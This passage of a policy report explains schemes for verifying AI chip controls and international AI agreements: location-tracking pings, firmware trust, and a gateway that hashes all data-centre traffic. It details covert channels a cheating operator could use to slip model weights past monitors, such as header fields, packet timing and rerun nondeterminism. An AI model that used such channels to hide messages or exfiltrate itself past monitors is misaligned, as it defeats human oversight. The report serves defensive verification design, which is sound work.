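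CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier think-tank study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated it at under $1 million for a software-only system. Government staffing would add relatively little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million through 2031, enough to pay ten people at the export-control bureau.

CSET is more cautious about the benefits. It expects tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says no one can know how much smuggling it would deter. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The simulations strengthen the case for pings over inspections, but they cannot show that either would keep China from getting enough chips for a large training run.

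### The case against tracking

Location may be the wrong thing to measure, because it doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The defence bill would partly address this by also requiring licences for remote access to AI chips.

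R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises another objection, that any mandatory reporting channel gives attackers something new to exploit. It also argues that adding the bill to a defence package has limited debate. The security risk depends on the design. An agent that only answers timed challenges gives attackers little to exploit, but a record of every advanced chip's location would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service or a thief. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. But the June amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of each exported chip's location and user.

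CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the 2025 draft did not specify what should happen if an owner faked the signals or broke the chip's secure hardware. It also warns that poorly designed controls could erode the trust that supports American dominance of the chip market. If buyers moved to Chinese accelerators, Nvidia would lose the sales and Washington would have no tracking on the replacements. This risk is serious, but no one has good evidence of its size. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf who want the fastest chips currently have few alternatives, and some might accept tracking in return for easier export licences, which Huizenga's amendment asks Commerce to consider.

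### What a foreign buyer could verify

Under the June amendment, the US Commerce Department would write the specification after consulting three other American departments and the public. No foreign government would have a formal role. Nvidia would still hold the keys used to sign its chips' firmware. The amendment requires a "trusted" server to time the pings, without specifying who must trust it. CSET recommends an outside operator to avoid conflicts of interest, but Beijing would be unlikely to be satisfied with this because the Commerce Department would certify the operator.

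The rules would apply only to chips outside the United States. That makes sense for export control, but it would be unacceptable in an agreement between equals, because each side would want the same checks on the other's chips. Huizenga's amendment also lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a buyer in one country could not assume its chips worked like those in another.

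The amendment also does not give buyers a right to audit the code. If Nvidia published the agent's source, a buyer could compile it and compare the result with the program Nvidia supplied. The buyer could also put a firewall around the server, allow only the timed exchanges and record everything that passed through. These checks would be good evidence that the agent itself was not sending out model weights or customer data.

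The exchanges are harder to check. Each challenge is a string of random-looking bits that could conceal a command, just as a secret number can trigger a hardware Trojan. A buyer could defend against this by hashing each challenge together with a random number of its own and giving the chip only the result. The buyer would send its number to the server with the chip's reply, so the server could still check the signature but could no longer choose exactly what the chip received. Some types of signature also contain random-looking values, which a compromised chip could use to leak a few bits in each reply.

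The firmware is the biggest obstacle. As long as the code beneath the agent is closed and Nvidia can replace it, a buyer cannot confirm that the mechanism only reports location. According to AI Frontiers, a firmware update would be enough to add location checks to existing chips. Nvidia could add an off switch the same way, either by choice or on US government orders. Its denial may therefore be true of today's chips without settling what they could do after the next update. FlexHEG would address this by requiring several states to sign each update, but the June amendment contains no similar requirement.

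China's fear of an off switch also has some basis in what American politicians want. Foster, an original sponsor of the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and a check of that licence before they could connect. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, but its supporters cannot promise that Congress won't require one later.

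On-site audits may be the easiest mechanism for a suspicious buyer to accept. An inspector who counts chips and copies their serial numbers leaves no code behind, and the buyer's staff can watch the whole visit. But an owner could put a false label on a chip, so the inspector would probably also want each chip to sign a challenge. Repeated visits would cost more per smuggled chip detected than pings would, but a buyer worried about hidden functions in its data centre might find the extra cost worth paying.

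## Checking a data centre without a jointly trusted chip

Most of the schemes so far try to make one piece of hardware trustworthy to every party. In a newer approach, each side instead brings its own equipment, and the wiring lets each side check what the other's equipment sends, so nobody has to trust a rival's processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a detailed version called the Secure Gateway Device, which would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash of all the data that passes through. They chose this approach partly because Ilhan and colleagues found that no single check on a chip's manufacture is enough.

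Earlier proposals contain parts of the idea. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips and the outside, so that text answers could get out but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A year later, Harack and colleagues proposed that networking equipment send hashes of a data centre's traffic to the verifier. They asked whether two mutually distrusting devices could do this if no jointly trusted device was available. In theory, the gateway is a fairly complete answer, but nobody has built one.

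### One packet through the gateway

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running in the prover's data centre. The prover's equipment decrypts the question at the edge of the site and passes it through the gateway to the AI chips, and the answer goes back the same way. The verifier cares more about the answers than the questions, because the gateway is mainly meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed.

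The answer travels in packets. Each packet has a payload, which contains the text, and a header, which contains technical details such as the port, a number that identifies the program the packet belongs to. A computer that opens a connection can choose from about 28,000 ports, so its choice could secretly convey about 15 bits. The first stage of the gateway, called an active warden, overwrites such values and keeps a table for translating them back, so that replies still reach the right program.

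The warden can set some fields to zero, but others have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could hijack the connection. Whoever chose these random values could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device picks a long string of bits and commits to it, for example by sending the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover's string begins 1011 and the verifier's begins 0110, the result begins 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's string. The devices prepare these values in bulk, and the warden must use them in order.

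The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The verifier's processor then computes one hash for each group of payloads and sends only the hashes out of the building, over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The verifier's processor might still leak information by varying the timing or the light, so the hashes pass through a device that the prover controls, which resends them at its own pace. A second splitter returns a copy of the resent hashes to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover's device has not altered them. Similar splitters let both sides check that the warden is using the agreed random values.

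The optical splitters are among the few parts that both sides have to trust. They have no transistors, so there is nowhere to put a hardware Trojan. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains that the simplest type is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Either side can also remove a splitter and take it to a laboratory.

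### Challenging a hash months later

The verifier now has a long list of hashes but none of the data, and it might try to guess what the hashes stand for. If each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word), the verifier could hash all roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up the match. Such guessing is hopeless when each hash covers 100 packets.

Suppose instead that each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and that the chatbot gave two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash six months later, the prover looks up the questions and answers it covers and sends them to a separate verification facility. The facility re-runs both questions on the declared AI model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the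 original, the verifier can accept that the declared model produced that traffic.

This would also make a secretly trained model hard to use. If the prover used it to answer customers, the answers would not match the declared model's. If the prover sent the model out of the building, the transfer would leave hashes that the prover could not explain.

The prover has to keep its data for as long as the verifier may challenge it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 H100-generation chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, in a wasteful format that uses about 200 bytes per token. A year of answers would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million in total, which they put at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. This figure covers only the drives, but a more compact format could make it many times smaller. The verifier would need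 200 petabytes to store one hash per packet, or two petabytes to store one per 100 packets.

If 0.1% of the prover's records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But a serious violation might involve far less than 0.1% of the records. A large AI model might take up one terabyte, less than a millionth of the year's traffic. If the prover sent out such a model once, disguised as ordinary answers, 3,200 challenges would have only about a 0.25% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take about 3.8 million challenges. This might be feasible, because 3.8 million groups of 150 tokens are only about three seconds' output for the whole cluster, although the facility would also have to process the original questions.

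### What could still get out

Even answers that pass every challenge can contain a hidden message. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so a re-run does not always produce the same tokens. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, so the prover could encode data by choosing among the answers that the verifier would accept.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the prover controls every answer, but a leak this fast would defeat the main purpose of the gateway.

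The best remedy is to make re-runs exact. The prover would record its software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together, so that the facility could repeat the calculations in the same order. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026, which gives identical results every time, reportedly with little loss of speed. If exact re-runs became standard, this channel would mostly disappear.

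The other known channels through the gateway are smaller or easier to close. The prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off, but at normal failure rates this would leak only about one kilobit a day. The prover could leak much more through the order in which packets from different customers leave, so the warden would have to impose a fixed order and a fixed number of packets per connection.

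All of this assumes that no other link leaves the building. A hidden radio transmitter or a signal on the power cables would bypass the gateway. Cankaya's wider design therefore adds guards, sensors, filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise. He thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them altogether. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a short result, such as the answer to a military planning question, would take seconds.

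The gateway also does little to control incoming data. Customers' questions are free-form text, so the prover could hide instructions in them. Harack and colleagues warn that AI systems that use the internet can carry data in and out, and that this may be impossible to verify fully.

Similar equipment already works elsewhere. The German stock exchange uses 60 network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a cable) to record and time-stamp trades, and researchers have built an active warden that can handle a link of 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation processed only about 39 megabits a second, whereas their example cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. That seems plausible for the electronics, but guarding a whole data centre against hidden transmitters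 would be a much larger job.

### The facility that re-runs the work

The gateway avoids jointly trusted processors partly by leaving the hardest task to the verification facility, which has to process the prover's AI models and customer data in readable form and produce findings that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing for this purpose "a tall order".

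Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre, ideally in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and its equipment, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if the other tried to seize it. Several such sites in different countries would prevent any one host from using a shutdown as a threat.

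This facility would rely on confidential computing, the protection that TEEs provide. Harack and colleagues say that no other part of their scheme strictly needs it. The facility would therefore depend on trust in commercial chips and be exposed to physical attacks like TEE.fail. Such attacks would be much harder in one small building guarded by both sides than in hundreds of data centres. But they acknowledge that the facility's security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a major crux.

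Automated tests might also give unclear results. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then examine the data and report a single yes or no. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards to stop them revealing what they saw. Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable.

Cankaya would instead put the facility inside the prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. It would contain three small clusters with different hardware and software. The prover would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three would receive the same data and re-run the same work, and a result would leave only if they agreed. Each cluster could use fast AI chips that its owner did not trust, controlled by a small, simple computer that the owner did trust. This computer would give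 the AI chips the question but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not copy it.

This design still requires each side to trust its own hardware. Cankaya recommends that a state distrust any processor it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspection. The United States and China could probably make the simple processors, but many smaller states would have to rely on an ally.

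The verifier's cluster is also a serious risk to the prover, because it handles the prover's secrets directly. It could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the two sides would need to agree on a limit for such faults. A leak of a few bits a second from the prover's AI chips might be tolerable, but Cankaya thinks even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the verifier's cluster could matter.

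Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility by letting the prover show mathematically that a declared model produced an answer, without revealing the model's internal values to the verifier. They are still slow. In the example Cankaya uses, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a fairly small language model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. These checks would be useful against widespread cheating but would probably miss a single brief transfer.

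### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps as one of six layers in a system, each of which could provide evidence of compliance by itself. The first layer is the security features in AI chips. The next two are separate devices: network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

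The other layers would cover some of the gateway's gaps. If the prover ran a forbidden job and kept the results inside the building, the gateway would record nothing unusual, but power meters might show that the chips were using more electricity than the declared work needed. Staff might also disclose the job. Large AI projects can involve many people (OpenAI credited 287 with contributing to GPT-4), although AI may reduce the number who need to know about a secret one.

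Taps on the links inside the data centre could capture more than a gateway at its edge, including the numbers that chips exchange during training. But these links carry far more data, and some are built into the same package as the AI chip. Tapping all of them would require changes to the hardware next to the chips, so the strongest version of this layer would lose much of its advantage in speed.

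*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also counts flexHEG as a network tap, because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. But both sides would still have to trust that processor.

### On the chip or outside it

| | Gateway outside the chips | Enforcement built into the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a violation | Records evidence but cannot stop the work | Can refuse to run the work |
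| Existing data centres | Operators can add it | Often needs new chips |
| Chip firmware | The verifier does not need to control it | Whoever controls updates can change the rules |
| Undeclared data centres | No effect | Can still work, if the chips resist tampering |
| Guards and inspections | Essential | Fewer, if the chips resist tampering |

Because the gateway cannot block anything, a prover does not have to fear a hidden off switch. Aarne and Petrie also think that agreements without automatic enforcement would probably be more stable. But the verifier may learn of a violation only months later, after a challenge fails. Even then, the failure might be due to a technical fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

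The gateway's clearest advantage is in firmware. The verifier compares the chips' output with a re-run, so it does not matter who signed their firmware or whether an owner has installed the latest version. The verification facility still needs software that both sides accept, and either side could refuse to approve a new test. A refusal would leave the old tests in place, whereas a deadlock over flexHEG's firmware could lock every chip. The facility can also apply new tests to old records, so a cheater would have to anticipate tests that do not exist yet.

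The main argument for on-chip mechanisms is that they can observe the computation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that they offer the most transparency, while devices outside the chip have to infer what it is doing and always leave some margin for error. A small undeclared share of computing may be harmless today, but it becomes more dangerous as better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips.

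Defenders of on-chip mechanisms can also argue that a chip that blocks forbidden work would do so even in an undeclared data centre. A gateway works only at sites that inspectors know about and can guard, and many frontier AI chips have no known owner. This argument is strong only if the chip can withstand a state's attacks, and nobody has shown that an existing AI chip can.

Recent AI chips already support confidential computing, an on-chip mechanism that Harack and colleagues think states could use fairly quickly to produce signed records of what the chips did. They would still place the chips under physical monitoring, so guards would still be needed. Confidential computing could also run alongside a gateway, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

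Harack and colleagues think that an entirely new mechanism might take as little as several months of concentrated work if it is built into an outside device, such as the gateway, whereas new chips would take years. A flaw in an outside device would also be cheaper to fix than one in the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It suggests that states might start with methods that are closer to ready and add secure on-chip mechanisms later.
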